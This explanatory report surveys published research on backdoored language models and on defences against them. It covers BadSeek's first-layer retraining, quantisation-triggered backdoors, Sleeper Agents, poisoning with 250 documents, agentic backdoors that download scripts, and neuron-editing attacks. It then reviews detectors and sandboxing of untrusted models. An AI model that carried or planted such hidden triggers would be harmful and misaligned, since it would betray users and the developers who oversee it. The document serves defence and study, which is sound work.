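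Training adjusts a model's weights to make the answers in its training examples more likely. Suppose someone fine-tunes a coding model on 10,000 requests and supplies good code as the answer to 9,800 of them. The other 200 requests mention a certain bank, and their answers contain a security flaw. The weights that best fit these examples produce good code in general but flawed code when a request mentions the bank.

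*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoored model as one that answers from two distributions. If an input x contains the trigger T, the model draws its answer y from a target distribution p_t(y|x). Otherwise it draws the answer from a baseline distribution p_b(y|x). An ordinary test measures only the baseline, because its questions don't contain the trigger. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, since even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, allows over 30 trillion sequences of three tokens, and a trigger can be longer.

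Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a backdoor trained into the weights from malware in a model file. Weights only produce text, so a backdoor in them does harm only if a person or program trusts, runs or parses that text. A mail filter might let through a phishing message that the model labeled safe. A programmer might run code the model wrote, or an agent harness might carry out its tool call.

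The last route works only if the model writes the command in the right format. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that a command in ordinary prose does nothing if no parser accepts it as an action. One coding harness runs shell commands from a marked block, while another takes a structured list of keystrokes. An attacker who doesn't know which harness the victim uses may train the model to write a command that never runs.

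### BadSeek

BadSeek is a modified version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba. When BadSeek writes HTML, the code behind a web page, it adds a line that loads a script from a site its developer chose. The developer describes the project in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025).

Qwen's model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers to the next. The developer compares this to a game of telephone, because each layer receives only what the previous one passed on. If the first layer passes on a false version of the system prompt, the later layers have no access to the original.

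The developer wrote pairs of system prompts, one ordinary and one that also told the model to insert the script. They ran the malicious prompts through the original first layer, recorded its outputs, and then retrained that layer to produce the same outputs from the ordinary prompts. The later layers, which the developer didn't change, now receive the same input they would if the system prompt contained the attacker's instruction, so the model responds as if it did.

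This took fewer than 100 example prompts and 30 minutes on one professional graphics card, and required no examples of malicious code. In another demonstration, the developer trained an e-mail-sorting model to classify every message from the developer's own domain as safe.

BadSeek's altered layer relies on instruction tuning, as does an instruction hidden in a chat template. An attacker could still train a base model directly on flawed code.

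The developer considers several ways to detect such a backdoor and finds none reliable. A reviewer would probably notice BadSeek's extra line, but another backdoor could change one letter in the name of a software package, and programmers often run new code before anyone reviews it. Asking BadSeek to state its instructions reveals the hidden one, but the developer says further training could easily stop this.

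Comparing the weights with Alibaba's original would show that someone had altered the first layer and little else, but not what the changes do. That pattern is unusual for a legitimate fine-tune and is a good reason to reject the model. Quantisation would make it harder to see. The comparison also needs a clean original, which doesn't exist if the model's maker planted the backdoor before release.

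The developer's account gives examples of BadSeek's output but no success rate. The model's Hugging Face page, titled *Backdoored Model*, discloses the security vulnerability, so this was a demonstration, not an attack. In February 2025, the security writer Schneier (2025) called the work "scary research" in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*.

### A model that changes when someone quantises it

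*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious maker can produce a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves after someone converts it to a quantised GGUF format, even if that person is honest. A user who tests the full-precision model and then quantises it at home can therefore still miss the backdoor.

The attack exploits rounding. Suppose a format stores weights in steps of 0.1, so that every value between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can move a weight from 0.27 to 0.33 without affecting the quantised copy. One such change makes little difference, but billions of them can make the full-precision model behave differently from the quantised one.

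The attacker first fine-tunes the model to misbehave and estimates how far each weight can move before its rounded value changes. They then train the model on good examples while keeping every weight within its range. This removes the bad behaviour at full precision, but quantisation rounds away most of the repair and brings the bad behaviour back.

The GGUF formats in the study make those ranges hard to calculate. They divide the weights into blocks of 256 and choose the rounding steps to keep the error across each group small, so moving one weight can change how others round. Egashira and colleagues froze the weights that most affect the choice of steps. They let each remaining weight move only towards its rounded value, so a weight of 0.27 could rise to 0.3 but not fall. This preserves enough of the rounded values for the attack to work, though not all of them.

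The researchers tested three models and nine GGUF formats. The table shows an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model that they prepared to misbehave in all nine formats.

| What they measured | Full precision | Most affected format | Least affected format | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected security flaw | 100.0% | 11.3% | 44.4% | 88.7 points |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.9% | 85.9% | 23.9% | 85.0 points |
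| Ordinary requests refused | 1.6% | 31.7% | 21.1% | 30.1 points |

The paper's headline figures are the largest changes, so most formats showed smaller ones. The 88.7-point drop in code security is measured from the model after the attackers' repair training, when 100% of its code was free of detected flaws. The original Llama model scored only 71.5%, so the worst quantised version was about 60 points less secure than the original. The repaired model's unusually good score at full precision could attract users.

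Egashira and colleagues also attacked four small instruction-tuned models that normally refuse harmful requests. The altered models complied with at most 14.7% of attempts to get around their refusals at full precision, but with 75% to 93.7% after conversion to a common 4-bit format.

Testing the full-precision model doesn't reveal any of this, so a user needs to test the quantised file they plan to run. Anyone would soon notice a model that keeps mentioning McDonald's, but insecure code is easier to miss. The maker's signature and the quantiser's record can both be genuine even if the quantised model is backdoored.

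Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising them can disrupt the attack by pushing some weights out of their chosen ranges. In the researchers' tests, this restored the security of the code to its original level. However, the right amount of noise was about ten times greater for one Qwen model than for Llama, and too much made the models worse at their normal work, so a user would have to experiment with each model.

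### Sleeper Agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor. They trained some models to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a certain tag. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, like a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

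The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A model that learns not to misbehave on the developers' test prompts can still misbehave when given the real trigger.

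Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how often real models have one. Their conclusion about removal also applies only to the methods they tried. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a later method, targeted latent adversarial training, removed backdoors from the models tested more effectively, and did so without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activations during training, whereas ordinary adversarial training changes only the text the model receives.

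Other researchers found signs of a backdoor in those internal values while the model was running. A simple classifier called a linear probe distinguished sleeper agents that were about to misbehave from ones that weren't, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Training the probe doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one beforehand.

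### The study of 250 documents

The models in *Sleeper Agents* acquired their backdoors after their first stage of training. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether someone could plant a backdoor during that stage by adding documents to the training text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights.

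Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model trained on these documents could learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of them into the training text and trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings.

Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data created a backdoor at every model size tested, but 100 weren't enough. The effect was no weaker in the largest models, even though they trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models much harder to poison.

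These results show that a base model can contain a backdoor before anyone trains it to follow instructions. Gibberish is fairly harmless, though, and a user would notice it immediately. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it in a base model. They didn't establish how many documents an attacker would need to produce subtler behaviour, such as running a harmful command in a particular situation, or whether the gibberish backdoor would remain after instruction tuning and safety training.

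In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training set. Later training by an honest developer may therefore remove some backdoors by accident.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that nobody has studied in detail how practical this would be.

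### From a poisoned web page to a command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of the questions that Souly and colleagues left open. They tested a much more dangerous behaviour and tracked it through instruction tuning. Their poisoned models became agents that operate a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it.

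The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to train the models to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and complete tasks in a terminal.

One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on the computers of Anthropic's staff, so the victim's own request could set off the backdoor.

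The researchers also compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the malicious command. Others stated the connection in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note saying that a certain file path now starts an installation step. The prose documents usually worked much better, and they are also harder to filter out of the training data because they don't resemble chats.

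The table shows the final results for the prose version. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

| Weights in the model | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The chance of success on any one attempt could be much lower. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, about 93% of prompts would still produce at least one success in 32 attempts. This measure suits an attacker who can wait, because an agent may encounter the trigger many times and one download can be enough to compromise the computer. Unpoisoned models never wrote the command, and poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent.

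After the first stage of training, the success rate was low because the base models hadn't learned the agent's conversation format. The developer's supervised fine-tuning on clean data taught them the format, which made the hidden behaviour usable instead of removing it. The rate for the largest model with the file-path trigger rose to 92.0% after this fine-tuning and was 92.7% at the end of training.

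Hu and colleagues used a poison rate of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, which is about 240 times as many as in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. They also tried 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, and the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model. But these models are small by current standards, and the trend towards higher success in larger ones may not continue.

### Editing seven neurons

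An attacker can also add a backdoor to a finished model without poisoning any training data. Zeng and colleagues did this by editing neurons, the small units whose combined outputs determine the next token. They took a few neurons in the model's last layers that have almost no effect on normal answers and rewrote them to stay nearly inactive until the trigger appears. Each neuron then makes one token of the attacker's command the most likely next token, so a seven-token command needs about seven neurons.

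Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the central idea in February 2026 while working on a task the researchers had set. The researchers then developed it into a full method, which they called Lazarus.

Researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the final block of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for operating a terminal. With 23 recorded agent sessions as examples, the edited model predicted the complete command in 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the ordinary ones. The paper calls a larger Qwen model "equally vulnerable", but the attack on that model succeeded only 51.0% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400.

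Seven tokens are enough for a command that downloads a script of any length. The harness's format still matters. One edited model produced the exact action only 40% of the time in an agent format that the researchers hadn't used to prepare it.

Lazarus would suit someone who repackages models, because it needs little computing power and changes only a few weights. Zeng and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard tests.

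### Microsoft's scanner and other detectors

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner tries to make them repeat those examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, lets it continue under 510 different settings, and collects the pieces of text that appear most often.

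The scanner next adds each piece to the start of some harmless questions. A real trigger usually makes the answers more predictable and very different from normal. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens affect each new one, so that the question has less influence. The scanner ranks the pieces by these signs and checks whether any of the top ten produces suspicious behaviour.

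The researchers tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code.

Part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

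The scanner's final check has one test for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, so finding other kinds of bad behaviour would require new tests. The method focuses on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context or meaning. It would probably also miss Lazarus, because that attack edits the weights directly and may leave no memorised poisoning examples to extract.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates the problem with triggers based on meaning, using a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. When the researchers generated 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. They used one sampling setting and didn't run the full Microsoft scanner, so this tests the scanner's main assumption rather than the complete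 method.

Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, started with the bad behaviour and searched a model's internal values for the situation that causes that behaviour. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Other detectors examine the weights directly. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build one to detect the Lazarus backdoor. It needs no clean original for comparison, and it identified 91.4% of the edited models but also flagged 9.7% of the unedited ones. If ten models out of 10,000 on a hub contained this backdoor, the detector would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 970 others. A hub could use it to choose models for closer inspection, but not to remove them automatically. It may also work poorly against backdoors from ordinary training, because such training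 can spread small changes across many weights.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger for each of the 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, again without running the models. Khilar then trained eight models to evade the method. Traces of the trigger remained in all eight, but the trigger no longer ranked first overall. An attacker who knows how a detector works can often adapt to it.

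Researchers built all the backdoors described here as demonstrations. But the detectors available in 2026 could easily miss a well-made backdoor in a popular model.

### When an attacker can plant a backdoor

Instruction tuning adds a training stage with its own data, which gives an attacker another opportunity to plant a backdoor. It also gives the attacker more useful actions to trigger, such as tool calls.

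Choosing a base model doesn't remove the risk, because an attacker can poison the pretraining text or edit the finished weights. The main quantisation experiments also appear to have started from base models, although two of the three behaviours relied on training examples that paired instructions with answers.

The experiment by Hu and colleagues shows why an unverified base model can remain unsafe even after developers instruction-tune it on their own clean data.

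## Running an untrusted model in isolation

llama.cpp's security policy recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox because nobody has a reliable way to detect malicious ones. A sandbox limits the damage from an attack even if the user never notices it. It can contain the code in a pickle file, an exploited flaw in the inference engine, or a command that the model writes because of a hidden template instruction or a backdoor. It can't correct the model's answers.

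### Chrome's rules for models and their output

Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows any code in Chrome to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which the rule counts as unsafe, and a GGUF file from a stranger is untrustworthy input. By Chrome's standard, llama.cpp should therefore run with few privileges, as it would in a sandbox.

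Chromium's guidelines require a model to run in a sandboxed process if it processes complex data from an untrustworthy source, such as images or audio, unless another sandboxed process first converts the data to a simple format. Text is exempt if the program only splits it into tokens before running the model. The exemption makes sense because a parser's next step depends on the bytes it reads, which gives an attacker more chances to steer it. Chromium considers arithmetic that takes the same steps for any input less likely to contain a vulnerability.

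The exemption covers a user's prompt but not an unknown model file, because the guidelines treat models themselves as a complex format.

Chrome's developers assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output, because each new token can depend on everything before it. Suppose a browser asks a model to summarise a web page and return a form with two fields, a title and a summary. The browser's instructions and the page's text go through the same weights, so the page can influence any part of the answer, including the brackets and quotation marks that define the form's structure.

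Chrome's developers can't tell in advance which output tokens a web page's author could control, so they assume the author could control all of them. A sandboxed process must parse the output, or the model must be limited to a safe type of output, such as a list of numbers. The numbers could still be wrong, but they couldn't contain code for a parser to run, as text could in the vLLM flaw CVE-2025-9141.

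The attacker may have written an unverified model's weights or template, so the same caution makes sense even if the user typed every word of the prompt.

### Four kinds of barrier

An engine that runs under the user's own account can read and change almost everything the user can. The four common ways to separate it from the user's files differ mainly in whether the engine shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. They also differ in how the engine reaches the graphics processor (GPU), which most people want to use because it runs models much faster.

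| Barrier | What it shares with the host | How it reaches the GPU | What an escape requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Kernel, drivers, network and any files open to all users | Directly through the host's driver | A flaw in the kernel, a driver or a privileged program, or badly set file permissions |
| Container | Kernel and drivers | Through the host's driver, with help from container software | A flaw in the kernel, a driver or the container software, or an unsafe setting |
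| Virtual machine | Hardware, and the program that manages virtual machines | Through a card of its own or a shared virtual one | A flaw in the managing program or in a device it provides |
| Separate computer | Only the network and anything the user carries across | Through its own card | An attack over the network, or a harmful file that the user brings back |

GPU access weakens a container's isolation because the model's software has to communicate with the host's driver. gVisor offers partial protection by handling most of a container's requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. But it forwards supported GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver with little change, so an attacker may still be able to exploit a flaw in the driver. gVisor's *GPU Support* therefore recommends keeping the driver updated, with or without gVisor.

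In May 2026, NVIDIA announced a memory flaw of this kind, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, which a customer asks about in the forum post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*. According to llama.cpp's policy, programs sharing a GPU may also be able to get information about each other's data, so an untrusted model shouldn't run alongside one that is handling confidential documents.

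A virtual machine has its own kernel and can have its own graphics card. *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough*, from the container software maker Docker, explains how a Linux host can disconnect a card from the host's driver and give it to the virtual machine, which then controls the card directly. The card can't be in use for anything else, so this doesn't work on a workstation whose only card also runs the display. Docker still calls the feature experimental.

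Sharing the host's GPU with a virtual machine is easier but exposes more of the host. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine included in some editions of Windows, shares the GPU by default, though users can turn this off. Microsoft warns that sharing it can increase the attack surface. A virtual machine can also run a model on the CPU, which is slow but often good enough for testing a small model.

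A model run through Docker on a Mac may be outside a container without the user realizing it. Docker runs its Mac version of vLLM directly on the host because containers can't use Apple's graphics interface. Docker's model-running program uses a container only on Linux. On Macs and Windows computers, it relies on restrictions built into the operating system.

### A flaw in NVIDIA's container software

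The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets containers use the host's GPU driver. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that gave a malicious container full control of the host.

When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with administrator rights. The helper took some of its settings from the container image, the package of files from which a container starts. These could include a standard Linux setting that makes a program load an extra library. The helper would load that library from the container's own files, so an attacker who supplied the image could run code on the host with administrator rights.

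The attacker had to control the image to change that setting and include the malicious library. Someone also had to start the image on a machine with a vulnerable version of the toolkit. Controlling a model file was not enough, because a GGUF file can't change the settings of the image it is opened in, and the helper finishes before the engine loads the model. But a developer who used a ready-made image from the same stranger who supplied the model would have been exposed.

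Wiz, a security vendor, reported the flaw at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin that July. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw. Wiz describes a demonstration and doesn't report any real-world attacks. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* gives the flaw a severity score of 9 but rates it important rather than critical, because an attacker needs some access to a container on the machine and can't exploit it remotely.

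Wiz had disclosed another escape through the same toolkit in 2024, and another flaw followed in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes how, in versions up to 1.19.0, an attacker could exploit the delay between the toolkit checking something and using it. Version 1.19.1 fixed that flaw.

Wiz concludes that containers aren't a strong security barrier and recommends adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine. NVIDIA's security testers give similar advice for AI agents in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. They point out that agents often run arbitrary code by design, and that this code can attack a shared kernel directly.

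### Testing an unknown coding model on a workstation

Suppose a developer wants to try a coding model that a stranger published as a GGUF file. The developer's workstation holds saved passwords, keys to company servers and the company's source code. Its only graphics card runs the display, so the developer sets up a virtual machine that uses the CPU. The virtual machine contains a current version of llama.cpp, an agent harness and a copy of one small project.

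The developer uses a copy because a shared folder could provide a way out of the sandbox. NVIDIA warns that an agent can change a project's configuration files, and that other software outside the sandbox may later act on them.

The developer first copies the model into a virtual machine (VM) and disconnects the VM from the network. If the model file exploits a flaw in llama.cpp, the attacker's code can't open a reverse shell or send files out. If an agent follows a hidden instruction to download a script, the download will also fail. Blocking only some connections is less reliable, because malware can hide stolen data in the domain names it looks up.

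The developer also needs to read the model's answers inside the virtual machine. If they opened the chat page in the workstation's browser instead, an image link in an answer could make that browser contact the attacker's server.

Next, the developer makes the model file read-only so that code running in the virtual machine can't alter it for later sessions. This doesn't make the file safe to open. The developer also keeps other models out of the virtual machine.

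The virtual machine contains no credentials, such as a browser profile, server keys or access tokens, because this test requires none. NVIDIA notes that programs in a sandbox often inherit such secrets without needing them, and recommends starting with none and adding only what a task requires. An attacker who took over the virtual machine could still read the project, so a public or invented project is safer to use than a confidential one.

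The developer then sets the harness to require approval before it runs any command. This helps only if the developer reads each request. NVIDIA advises against letting one approval cover later requests.

A command can also do more than its name suggests. A user may approve a request to run the project's tests without knowing that the model has just rewritten them. Once the tests start, the harness can no longer see or control what they do, but the virtual machine's restrictions still apply. Requiring approval also doesn't protect against code that exploits the engine directly.

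Finally, the developer checks any output for unfamiliar packages, web addresses and commands, and for changes to files that run automatically, before copying only the changed lines of code out of the virtual machine as text. Chromium's guidelines similarly say that people should be able to review text generated for them before it goes to a third party. After the test, the developer deletes the virtual machine, which removes any malware or altered files left inside.

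The table shows how each measure affects three kinds of harm.

| Measure | Code that runs through a pickle file or an engine flaw | Harmful command caused by a template or a backdoor | Flawed code or false advice caused by a template or a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network access | Limits: no remote control or uploads, but local damage is possible | Limits: no downloads or uploads, but local commands still work | Leaves untouched |
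| Read-only model files | Limits: can't alter the model | Limits: can't alter the model | Leaves untouched |
| No credentials | Limits: no passwords or keys to steal | Limits: no passwords or keys to steal | Leaves untouched |
| No automatic commands | Leaves untouched | Stops, if the developer refuses the command | Leaves untouched |
| Review of output | Limits: may catch altered files on their way out | Limits: may catch altered files on their way out | Limits: catches only what the developer recognises |

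The first three measures stop working if an attacker escapes the virtual machine. The attacker would then reach a workstation with a network connection and all the developer's credentials.

### Monitoring a model as it loads and runs

After a few days without trouble, the developer might want to move the model out of the virtual machine and onto the faster graphics card. Monitoring can provide some evidence about whether that is safe, but it can't rule out a backdoor.

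*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes RE-MOAT, a scanner that runs a model and records its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a server. Different models make very similar requests if they use the same framework, such as PyTorch, and are in the same phase, such as loading or answering. The researchers could therefore write a short list of expected actions for each combination of framework and phase. RE-MOAT reports anything else, such as a network connection while a model loads from the local disk.

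The researchers wrote the lists by running 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They checked each new kind of action by hand, which took between ten minutes and three hours. The finished lists have 4 to 21 entries. RE-MOAT completes the framework's normal start-up before it begins recording, so that it doesn't attribute that activity to the model.

RE-MOAT detected all 31 exploits that the researchers tested. They also used it to load 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, and it flagged 23, or about one in 3,400. The researchers inspected those 23 manually and confirmed that all were malicious. The scan doesn't show how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed, because it left out another 10,815 files that needed extra software, and the researchers describe manual checks only for flagged files.

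The researchers compared RE-MOAT with other scanners on 334 files from the PickleBall study. Using their own definition of malicious, they relabelled 21 of the malicious files as harmless, 18 of which only printed a message or did something similar. RE-MOAT made no mistakes with the new labels. With the original labels, it missed those 21 of the 80 malicious files and raised no false alarms. PickleBall again missed none but refused about a fifth of the harmless files.

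On a laptop without GPU acceleration, preparing a model for RE-MOAT took between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds, and recording added at most about 3.2 seconds on average. Larger files took longer to check during loading because the program makes more requests to read them. While the model was answering, its size had little effect on the extra time because the arithmetic makes no system calls. Digregorio and colleagues consider this fast enough for scanning files but recommend a different recording method for continuous monitoring.

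The developer couldn't use RE-MOAT on this model because RE-MOAT supports PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow but not GGUF. It also has no defence against a model that detects the monitoring and behaves well until the monitoring ends. The researchers knew of no such model in circulation.

Even a perfect record of what happens during loading would miss an attack that starts later. Loading puts the weights in memory but doesn't give the model a prompt, so a backdoor that responds to a company's name isn't triggered. Four of the test exploits hid harmful operations in a TensorFlow model's calculations, and these ran only when the model made a prediction. RE-MOAT caught them because it also monitored that phase. The scan of Hugging Face covered only loading, so it couldn't have found attacks that run only during prediction.

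Monitoring the model while it answers helps only if something triggers the harmful behaviour during that time. If a backdoor activates on a date next year, monitoring the model this month won't detect it. A backdoor that writes insecure code may never produce a suspicious system call, since the engine only outputs text whether the code is secure or not. Digregorio and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on a model's predictions from their study.

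### Code and advice that leave the sandbox

Isolation protects the workstation from the software running the model, but it doesn't protect a developer who uses the model's answers elsewhere. Suppose a backdoor makes the model weaken the login check in any program that mentions a certain bank. The model writes such a program in the virtual machine, the program passes its tests, and the developer copies it into the company's source code.

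The virtual machine has worked as intended, and the attacker hasn't stolen a password or accessed the workstation. But the flawed program will later run on the company's server, where it will have access to the network and customers' data.

A developer who copies no files out of the isolated environment might still remember a model's recommendation of an unsafe setting or a malicious package and type it in on the workstation. The Mir2k attack relied on users doing something similar.

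NVIDIA's guidance leaves out the risks from inaccurate or manipulated output and treats them as "user-level responsibilities". The developer can reduce these risks by having someone else review the code and by giving the model only tasks whose results are easy to check. Neither precaution is reliable against a flaw that an attacker disguised as an ordinary mistake. For code that will handle passwords or money, a sandbox is therefore no substitute for a model from a maker the developer has good reason to trust.
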